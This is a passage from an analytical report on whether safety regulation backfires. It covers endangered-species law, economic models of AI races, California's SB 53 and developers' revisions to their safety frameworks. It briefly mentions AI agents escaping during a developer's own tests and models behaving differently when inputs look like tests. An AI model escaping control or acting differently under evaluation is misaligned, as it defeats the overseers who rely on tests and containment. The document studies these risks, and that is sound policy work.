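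*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) examines a different cause of death, government campaigns that asked people to save electricity. The savings targets varied between regions and over time. Mortality rose where the targets were higher, mostly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly.

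The shutdowns did not make all of those deaths inevitable, because the government could have told old people to keep their air conditioning on. An estimate of how many deaths the shutdowns caused therefore depends on whether the baseline includes the energy-saving campaign, which was a separate decision made in response to the shutdowns.

### Landowners and the woodpecker

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to damage the habitat of an endangered species, even on private land. But the restriction applies only once the species lives there, so an owner can avoid it by making the land unsuitable first.

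Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this behavior in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, which could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Lueck and Michael studied more than 1,000 forest plots of potential habitat between 1984 and 1990. Owners closer to existing colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them younger.

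Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near the birds' habitat were quick to cut timber and tended to clear whole areas. The evidence that owners destroyed habitat to avoid the law is good because it shows a pattern across many plots and does not rely on a few angry landowners.

It is much less clear that the law left the woodpeckers worse off overall. In 1995 nearly four-fifths of the surviving colonies were on public land, where no private owner could cut the trees in advance. The law also protected the colonies already on private land. To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare the habitat that owners destroyed because of the law with the habitat that owners and the government would have cut without it.

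The incentive to cut early also seems to have weakened after the government changed the rules. In 1992 it drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect. In 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor agreements, under which owners look after the birds they already have and face no new restrictions if more arrive. According to News From The States, owners can even remove the newcomers' nesting trees if they give 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to move the birds. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. The timing fits the rule changes but does not prove that they were responsible.

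### How often safety rules backfire

These cases are well known partly because somebody suspected that the rule had backfired, so they cannot show how often rules do. Suppose a country has 1,000 safety rules and a critic publishes five striking examples of rules that backfired. The critic could publish the same five whether 20 rules had backfired (2 percent) or 200 had (20 percent). Readers would learn that rules can backfire, but could not tell which rate was correct.

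Collecting more examples of failed regulation does not solve this problem. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* brings together four studies of how the Endangered Species Act affects private landowners, and all four found that the Act encouraged behavior that hurt conservation. These findings strengthen the case against one part of one law but provide very little evidence about safety rules in general.

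A retrospective review could give a failure rate if it started from a complete list or random sample of rules, drawn up before anyone knew how they had turned out. It would then have to estimate what would have happened without each rule and count harms outside the rule's target, such as road deaths caused by an aviation rule. None of the studies above does this. Newman and colleagues compare the cost of airline child seats with the costs in a broad review of several hundred life-saving measures. But that review gives each measure's cost per year of life saved, which can't be used to work out how many rules increased deaths.

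We have no good estimate of the share of safety rules that increase the harm they were meant to reduce. Even a reliable figure would be only a starting point for AI, because a rule for a few companies at the frontier of a changing technology may differ from most of the rules in the sample.

### How well the effects of AI measures are known

A calculation like the one for airline seats is easy to set up for AI. Suppose all developers start out equally dangerous, and a testing law causes some to leave and makes the rest 10 percent less dangerous. If leaving makes a developer 10 percent more dangerous, up to half could leave before the law raised overall risk. The limit falls to about 17 percent if leaving makes a developer 50 percent more dangerous, and to about 5 percent if it makes a developer three times as dangerous.

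Newman and colleagues could look up the danger of driving a mile, but there is no such figure for how much more dangerous a model becomes when its developer moves to another country. For AI rules, this calculation therefore does little more than identify what we would need to know.

Still, some measures depend on such unknowns much less than others. The table gives a rough, judgment-based ranking of seven measures, starting with the one whose effects are easiest to predict.

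| Measure | Evidence about its direct effect | How far its net effect depends on others' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Fair | Somewhat |
| Incident reporting | Limited | Somewhat |
| Whistleblower protection | Limited | Somewhat |
| Capability testing | Good on what models can do, weak on harm prevented | Moderately |
| Compute thresholds | Depends on the rule attached to them | Heavily |
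| Licensing | Almost none for frontier AI | Heavily |
| Enforced slowdown | Almost none | Almost entirely |

**Protecting model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them is the closest of the seven to a well-understood safeguard, because most of what it has to achieve is inside the company. Companies can hire people to try to steal the weights, fix the weaknesses they find, and test again. This gives quick feedback on defenses that resemble ordinary computer security, a field with long experience. It is harder to know how often skilled spies succeed, because a victim may never notice. A thief that fails might put more effort into building its own model, but it probably had good reason to do that already. The benefit will be small if a similar model is soon free to download.

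California can count AI incident reports and see how quickly they arrive, but it can't easily tell whether a rise means that AI is becoming more dangerous or only that companies are getting better at spotting trouble. Road deaths are easier to interpret because almost all of them come to light whether or not anyone is looking. The first major test of California's reporting rule was also discouraging, because the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify as a reportable incident.

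Nobody has shown how many later accidents an incident report prevents, and the number depends on what officials and other developers do with the report. A company might also look less hard for incidents it would have to report. A reporting rule could therefore be counterproductive at a careless company, though probably not at one that needs to find the faults anyway to make its product work.

Whistleblower protection is hard to evaluate by counting complaints, because few complaints could mean that a company is safe or that its staff are too frightened to speak. Researchers could survey employees before and after a law takes effect, asking whether they know of serious risks and whether they would report them. This would be fairly cheap, but it would measure willingness to speak, not the harm that speaking prevented. The most obvious side effect is that executives might share dangerous information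 with fewer people. That would weaken internal safety work, but it seems unlikely to make a catastrophe much more likely on its own. A company also has little reason to move abroad over a rule that costs it almost nothing. The direction of the law's effect on risk is therefore easier to guess than its size.

Capability tests produce more numbers than any other measure here, and other people can often repeat the tests. A high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have missed the right method or the model may perform differently when its input looks like a test. There is little evidence on how much harm the tests have prevented, since no one observes what a delayed or altered model would have done otherwise.

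Testing has already had one serious side effect, the attack on Hugging Face, so a law that required more tests of hacking ability without requiring secure test environments could cause the incidents it was meant to prevent. A restriction that applies only after a company finds a dangerous capability would also give the company an incentive to avoid the restriction by not looking, much as the woodpecker protections gave landowners an incentive to avoid restrictions on their land. Requiring the test itself, and checking that it was thorough, would reduce this problem.

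A regulator can predict whom a compute threshold will cover today, but the threshold's effects depend on what it requires. Developers have little reason to avoid a threshold that requires them to publish a document. If crossing it triggers a costly approval process, however, they may stop just short of it or find ways to get the same ability from less computation, which would steer research toward methods the threshold doesn't capture. Nobody has measured how strong this tendency is. As the woodpecker study suggests, researchers could check whether an unusual number of models finish training just below the threshold. They would still have to find out whether those models were more dangerous than the ones their developers would otherwise have built.

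Licensing frontier AI is still only a proposal in the United States, so there are no results to study yet. Experience with other products shows what approval systems tend to cost and how long they take, but most of those products, unlike AI models, don't improve during the months of review. Whether licensing makes the world safer depends on the licensing agency's skill and on how refused applicants respond. They might fix the fault, release the model elsewhere or sell the company to a larger one that already has a license. A regulator could reasonably expect applicants to fix a simple fault, but has little basis for predicting how common each response would be overall.

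OpenAI's two-week pause after the July attack gives almost no information about what would happen if a government stopped every company it could reach for several years. The direct effect of such an enforced slowdown seems easy to measure, because inspectors could check whether large training runs had stopped. Whether it achieves its purpose of making a catastrophe less likely depends on whether rivals stop too, what researchers do with the time, and how fast development goes when the limit ends. Chip controls are the closest existing large-scale experiment, and experts still dispute their net effect.

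## Whether a safety standard can make firms invest less in safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal model to show that a minimum safety standard can leave an AI product less safe than no rule would, even if the companies were already exceeding the minimum. The standard requires companies below it to improve and lets companies above it carry on as before. But an AI product often passes through several companies, and a rule for one of them changes what the others find worthwhile.

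### The model

A developer builds a general AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The developer might train a language model, for instance, and the specialist might turn it into a tool for hospitals. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety that the specialist's finished product must reach.
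2. The developer adds an amount of safety, *d*.
3. The specialist sees what the developer has done and adds a further amount, *s*.
4. The product earns revenue that rises with its total safety, *d* + *s*, and the firms share it.

Either firm can also give up, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest case, all the cost and revenue parameters are 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Their payoffs are then

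developer: 0.5 × (*d* + *s*) − *d*²

specialist: 0.5 × (*d* + *s*) − *s*²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Without a rule, the specialist gains 0.5*s* from its own work and spends *s*² on it. Its net gain is largest when *s* is 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same calculation, so each firm adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

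Now suppose the regulator forbids the specialist from selling anything with a safety level below 0.49. The product is already at 0.50, but under the rule the developer can invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist then spends 0.2401 and earns 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which is better than its old payoff of 0.1875. Safety therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

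The developer could not have done this without the rule. If it had invested nothing, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer would have received 0.125.

The same reasoning gives the range of harmful minimums. A developer that invests nothing receives half of the minimum, *m*, so it prefers to invest nothing when 0.5*m* is more than 0.1875, that is, when *m* is above 0.375. The specialist can do all the work without a loss if 0.5*m* − *m*² is not negative, so *m* can be at most 0.50. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore lowers safety to that minimum, while minimums below 0.375 change nothing. The harm is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety.

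When the minimum is above 0.50, the specialist can't afford to do all the safety work, so the developer has to contribute just enough to keep it in business. Safety rises with the minimum, up to 2. Above 2, the firms cannot both break even, so they abandon the product.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
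|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row is the best for safety and also leaves both firms better off than they were without a rule. Each firm pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only half of the revenue they bring in, so both invest too little without regulation. Regulation makes their promises to invest more binding. Otherwise, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had invested, and the developer knows this.

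Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. This explanation is less cynical than regulatory capture, but it applies only to a developer and the firms that build on its work, not to rival developers.

### How far the result extends

The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and each firm gets some share of the revenue, there is always a minimum that lowers safety when it binds only the specialist. They consider a minimum just below the level of safety the firms reach on their own. If safety falls to that minimum, the developer loses almost no revenue, but it can invest substantially less because the specialist has to make up the difference.

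The range of harmful minimums depends on how the firms share the revenue. If the developer gets 20 percent, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.50 lower safety. If it gets 80 percent, the range runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. The most worrying case is therefore a dominant developer with many dependent customers. Safety can still fall if the firms renegotiate after the regulator announces the rule. With a minimum of 0.49, they agree to give the developer about 88 percent of the revenue, and safety falls to 0.49.

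In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in the product's performance as well as its safety. The result holds if both firms would have invested in both qualities without a rule. If they would have invested only in performance, safety would already have been zero, and a minimum standard could not reduce it. The argument therefore applies only if companies do valuable safety work voluntarily.

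The revised paper also reports that a rule for the developer alone never backfires. In the example, the minimum of 0.49 for the specialist does no harm if the regulator also forbids the developer to contribute less than the 0.25 it already contributes.

The model assumes that firms always obey the minimum, but relaxing this assumption changes little. If a specialist that misses the minimum can still sell its product and pays a fine of 0.001, about half a percent of its usual payoff, minimums between about 0.41 and 0.50 still lower safety. This is because the developer can cut its investment until the specialist only slightly prefers filling the gap to paying the fine.

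Treating safety as a single number is a more serious simplification, since it implies that a specialist can replace anything the developer leaves out. A firm that makes hospital software can add filters and warnings, but it cannot protect the developer's model weights from theft, and it could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during OpenAI's own tests in July. If a developer cut back on such work, the loss would be much greater than the fall from 0.50 to 0.49 suggests.

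Competition could reduce the effect. A specialist that has to do all the safety work might switch to a developer that does more of it, which would discourage developers from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues leave this question open.

The researchers built a model partly because they consider testing each kind of rule in practice prohibitive. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer reducing its safety work because a law applied to its customers. The theorem is a good reason to examine certain laws closely, but it does not show how often the effect occurs or how large it is.

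The theorem also counts against a fairly specific kind of law, a lenient version of the proposal that governments regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying AI models alone. Rules on developers do not backfire in the model, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois impose their duties on developers of frontier AI. An opponent of early regulation who cites the theorem should also accept its other half, that a stricter rule covering both firms makes the product safer and both firms richer.

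### Safety frameworks after disclosure became law

A law could weaken developers' safety work by giving them a reason to promise less, an effect the model leaves out. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the safety framework that the developer wrote and published. The developer can lower this legal minimum by changing the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification.

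The frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. According to the paper, it is also legally unclear what would count as breaking such a framework. A company with a framework this vague has little need to weaken it to avoid a fine.

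*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked how individual commitments changed when seven developers revised their frameworks, comparing twelve pairs of successive versions. Of about 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The new version mentions only "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

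The weakening of commitments started before the disclosure laws, so it is not strong evidence that the laws backfire. Zhu reports that the share of weakened commitments was 78 percent in revisions before January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and 72 percent in later ones. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from so few revisions.

These percentages also leave out the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted. A company that loosens two promises and adds three has not necessarily become less careful. The last column of the table includes new commitments, using Zhu's counts for each revision. The last row excludes Meta, which added 57 commitments in a single revision.

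| Revisions | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments | Weakened, as a share of all changes, including new commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 1, 2026 | 78% | 57% |
| Since January 1, 2026 | 72% | 41% |
| Since January 1, 2026, without Meta | 77% | 52% |

With new commitments included, the frameworks seem to have improved after the law took effect, but most of the difference comes from Meta. Without Meta, the two periods are too similar to show whether the frameworks got better or worse. Companies could also have prepared for the laws in revisions that count as "before", since the EU's duties began in August 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections to their frameworks in 2025 on dangers such as manipulation and misaligned AI.

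Zhu's counts have other limits. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The counts also weight every commitment equally. In 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and removing one of these counts the same as dropping one item from a list of planned tests. Finally, the counts cover only written frameworks, and a company may weaken or strengthen its framework without changing what its engineers do.

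We therefore don't know whether the laws made frameworks better or worse, but the evidence shows that putting a framework into law did not stop companies from weakening it. To prevent this, a legislature would have to set some of the requirements itself, and it would again risk choosing the wrong ones.

Zhu's clearest finding is that the changes are hard to notice. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the company, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Someone who read only these explanations would have missed 64 percent of the significant changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention of the general topic counts as disclosure. Under the stricter standard, readers would have missed 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. The share of changes readers would have missed did not fall after SB 53 took effect.

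A company can comply with SB 53 by explaining why it revised its framework, without listing each promise it changed. The EU's code of practice requires slightly more, a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, but a general description can satisfy that too. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of its largest one, so the work can't be prohibitive. Zhu's proposal would take little effort and make it much easier to find out whether the law is backfiring.

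### Compliance work and other safety work

There is less evidence for the worry that paperwork will crowd out useful safety research than for the worry about frameworks. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many hours safety teams spend on SB 53 or the EU code, or of what they would otherwise have done with that time. The closest available evidence is Amodei's impression of the effort that went into Anthropic's voluntary policy.

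How much compliance reduces a company's safety work depends on the share of the safety team's time it takes, how useful it is compared with the work it replaces, and how many people the company hires in response. Compliance work can be useful, since writing down a test plan may reveal a gap in it. If compliance takes 10 percent of a team's time and is half as useful as the work it replaces, the team achieves 5 percent less, and the company can make up for this by enlarging the team by about 5 percent.

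The evidence on present laws suggests that they reduce safety work only slightly, if at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the more modest ones that passed mirror what the industry already does. Requiring companies to continue their existing work takes little time away from it, but the direct benefit is also small, so even a slight reduction in safety work could matter.

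There are some signs of extra paperwork. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy, and it issued four versions of the framework between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Zhu. It also moved its security audit commitments from the main policy to the framework. Writing and checking all this took staff time, but four versions in eight months would not occupy a large safety team for long.

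Researchers could survey safety staff about how they spent their time before and after a law took effect, but the results would be hard to interpret. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53's rules for large developers cover only about five to eight companies, and these companies have been changing quickly for other reasons. For example, OpenAI's safety staff surely changed how they spent their time in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, regardless of California's requirements.

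### Compliance costs and large firms

Part of the cost of obeying a law is the same for every company. If a safety framework and its reports cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Rules that apply equally to every company can therefore give large companies an advantage over small ones.

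The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a useful comparison. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Overall, both effects had disappeared by the end of the year, but the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

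The GDPR study supports the claim that a rule can favor large firms, but also shows that the effect can be temporary. It is weaker evidence about SB 53, because the GDPR covers companies of every size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup avoids most of the cost. The study does suggest that exempt small developers could still lose business, because customers might prefer a supplier whose safety framework the state can enforce, just as websites kept the larger suppliers.

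The EU's heavier duties depend on how capable a model is, so a small company with a very capable model could face them.

A developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on the full duties while it is still much smaller than its main rivals. If the CSIS review is right that the laws mirror industry practice, the established companies have already paid for most of what the rules require, and the newcomer has not. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model is unlikely to give up over a cost of 1 percent of its revenue. An approval process that delayed its models by several months would be a much greater obstacle.

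The penalties also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold and a negligible share for the largest developers. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A developer with a larger training run would therefore have faced a larger maximum fine.

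No published figures seem to show what SB 53 or the EU code costs companies of different sizes, or whether either has changed the number of frontier developers. Such a change would be hard to detect so soon, because the cost of chips already keeps most companies out.

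## Whether rivals gain or cut corners when one side is regulated

A safety rule binds only the developers a government can reach, and the others may respond in ways that undo its benefit. Activity may also move to places, firms or methods the rule does not cover, which is called displacement. For example, developers might relocate, or investors and customers might switch to a less careful rival, which then takes the lead. A rule could also slow the leading developer until its rivals catch up, and the closer race could make all of them take more risks.

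Opponents of regulation often argue that regulating risks losing ground to competitors, as Sacks did when he warned that China would not accept the same constraints. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the Trump administration among the critics who cite this risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), however, argues that the "wild west" of Chinese AI development is largely a myth.

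### How much displacement it takes

Suppose a rule makes the developers who stay less dangerous by a fraction *a*. A share *m* of all activity leaves, and becomes more dangerous by a fraction *b*. If all activity was equally dangerous at first, the rule raises overall risk when

*m* × *b* > (1 − *m*) × *a*.

The limits in the earlier example of a testing law come from this condition.

Rivals who were never under the rule can also become more dangerous, without anyone moving. If they account for a share *u* of the danger and respond by becoming more dangerous by a fraction *c*, the rule backfires when

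*u* × *c* > (1 − *u*) × *a*.

A rule's benefit is much easier to cancel when the rule covers less of the danger. A rule that covers 70 percent of the danger and cuts that share by a tenth still lowers the total unless the uncovered rivals become more than 23 percent more dangerous. If it covers only 30 percent, a rise of just over 4 percent among the uncovered rivals is enough to cancel the benefit.

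Neither condition accounts for which developer is most advanced. If that developer causes most of the danger, its departure matters far out of proportion to its share of the industry.

### Punishment, rewards and voluntary promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two teams for a large prize. In each round, a team either bears the cost of developing safely and moves at speed 1, or takes shortcuts and moves at a higher speed *s*. If a team that always took shortcuts wins, it has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy what has worked well for others.

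When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, there are three possible outcomes:

- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development is better for the teams as a group, and it spreads without help.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development is better for the group, but shortcuts spread.
- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, shortcuts are better for the group, and they spread.

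If shortcuts make a team 50 percent faster, the boundaries are at 33 and 78 percent. The teams need an outside push toward safety only between those boundaries.

In the model, a safe team can punish a reckless one by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but the safe team loses some speed too. This reduces shortcuts in the middle range, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. But if punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also reduces shortcuts when *p* is low, which makes the teams worse off on average. Rewards, which help other safe teams go faster, avoid this loss but usually reduce shortcuts less in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

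This result has limits as an argument against regulation. Lower welfare here means slower innovation, and punishment does not increase shortcuts in any of the three ranges. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. Under that assumption, if safe development is worth 1 unit and development with shortcuts is worth 1.5 units when nothing goes wrong, shortcuts are better for the group whenever *p* is below 33 percent. If a disaster would also do a total of 10 units of harm to everyone else, shortcuts are better only when *p* is below about 4 percent. For the catastrophes at issue here, the range in which punishment lowers welfare therefore nearly disappears.

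A regulator who doesn't know *p* could also let the teams decide whether to commit to safety. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, teams may promise before the race to develop safely. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and only a team that breaks it is punished, either by its rival or by an outside institution. A team can refuse to promise and take shortcuts without penalty, but a rival that was willing to promise will then usually take shortcuts too. Han and colleagues find that this arrangement avoids over-regulation when risk is low and produces safer behavior than punishment alone when risk is in the middle range.

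California's SB 53 is a partial example because it holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. Unlike the teams in the model, these developers must have a framework, but they can keep its promises vague, which the model does not allow.

### When a rival keeps racing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, try to explain why.

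In their model, two firms improve their AI at the same steady speed. Each can stop improving it at any time but cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster and they continue to earn profits.

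A firm wants to continue as long as its profits grow faster, in percentage terms, than the hazard it faces. When the hazard is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the hazard is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, they don't race to disaster. Both stop by the time the hazard reaches the rate at which profits grow when neither firm is ahead, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too. By the same reasoning, if a law publicly stops one firm earlier, the other may continue for a while but will stop by that point.

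The model also supports the worry about a closer race. With one set of illustrative numbers, the growth rate of a firm's profits is 0.3 plus its rival's share of the market. When two firms are level, each has half the market, so each has a growth rate of 0.8 and will accept a hazard of up to 0.8. A firm two units of technology ahead leaves its rival 12 percent of the market, so it will accept a hazard of up to about 0.42. A rule that slows only the leader until the follower catches up could therefore make both firms take more risk, while a rule that holds back the follower could make the leader more cautious.

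It is harder for a firm to stop racing when its rival would be slow to find out. The firm loses ground until the rival learns that it has stopped, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for this to happen, if one unit of time is a year. That is reassuring, but the example assumes that each firm is certain the other is rational.

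If a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, much shorter delays can lead to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that, with an average delay of two years, both firms race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, they might both stop at once or both race forever. Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

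Faster detection usually helps, but not always. At a trust level of 8 percent, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below about seven months. Between those two thresholds, neither firm stops.

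Firms can also hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the gap between the AI that companies have released and the AI they use internally. The longer a company can hide a new capability, the larger the lead it can build by breaking an agreement before its rival can respond, and the more tempted it is to do so. Early disclosure rules may therefore have a long-run benefit that their opponents rarely count. But SB 53's reports on internal models go to the state, so they would make an agreement easier to keep only if the state could assure each company that the others were complying.

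### One restrained lab or a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraining one lab with restraining all of them. It models three equally careful labs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A lab that reaches this final level earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

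Each of the three labs goes too fast because it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and because it gains by taking the prize from its rivals, although one of the three will win it however fast they go. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083, whereas labs acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025.

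| Rule in the model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab limited to 10% | 46% at the other two | 68% |
| One lab limited to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% on safety, with no limit on speed | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit with no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

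When one lab holds back, the other two slow down here, contrary to the displacement argument. Each now has only one serious competitor, so it has a better chance of winning the prize and more to lose. If the prize were smaller relative to what a lab is worth without it, they could speed up instead. Even then, restraining one of three equally dangerous labs would raise overall risk only if the other two each became about 50 percent more dangerous.

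Restraining only one lab isn't harmful in this model, but nearly stopping it achieves just 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The risk also falls from 75 to 53 percent if there are two labs instead of three, so in this model the concentration that critics of regulation fear would slow the race.

The model assumes that all labs are equally careful, so it doesn't show whether a careful lab should fear a careless one. The 75 percent, and the 18 months the labs take without a rule, are scenario inputs rather than estimates, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong competition must be to produce that split. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common limit lowers risk to 3.8 percent, a much smaller fall.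 The limit is also extreme, since it nearly halts capability research and stretches the 18 months to 69.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and lacks the penalties that make promises effective in Han and colleagues' model. It also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

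In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Its audits could still lower risk by making the labs do more safety work. The labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster, much as Peltzman thought drivers with seat belts would. In one set of calculations, where safety research becomes more productive, the extra speed offsets 26 to 34 percent of the benefit, so risk still falls. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory without changing the incentive to race.

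In this model, a common rule slows the labs to the coordinated pace. They would also slow to that pace if each published every discovery immediately, because none could then get ahead. But foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, would read the discoveries too.

### A race between volunteers

These models assume that people respond to incentives in particular ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how volunteers behaved in a similar race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

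The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

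From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The share was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who liked gambling would choose differently from those who didn't, but the data supported neither prediction.

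The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. One step would therefore raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent.

This evidence is fragile because the result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. The estimates also point the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe, since those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again.

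Players' reactions to each other were clearer. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 80 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. This fits the fear that one careless developer makes others careless, although the researchers warn that such associations don't prove causation.

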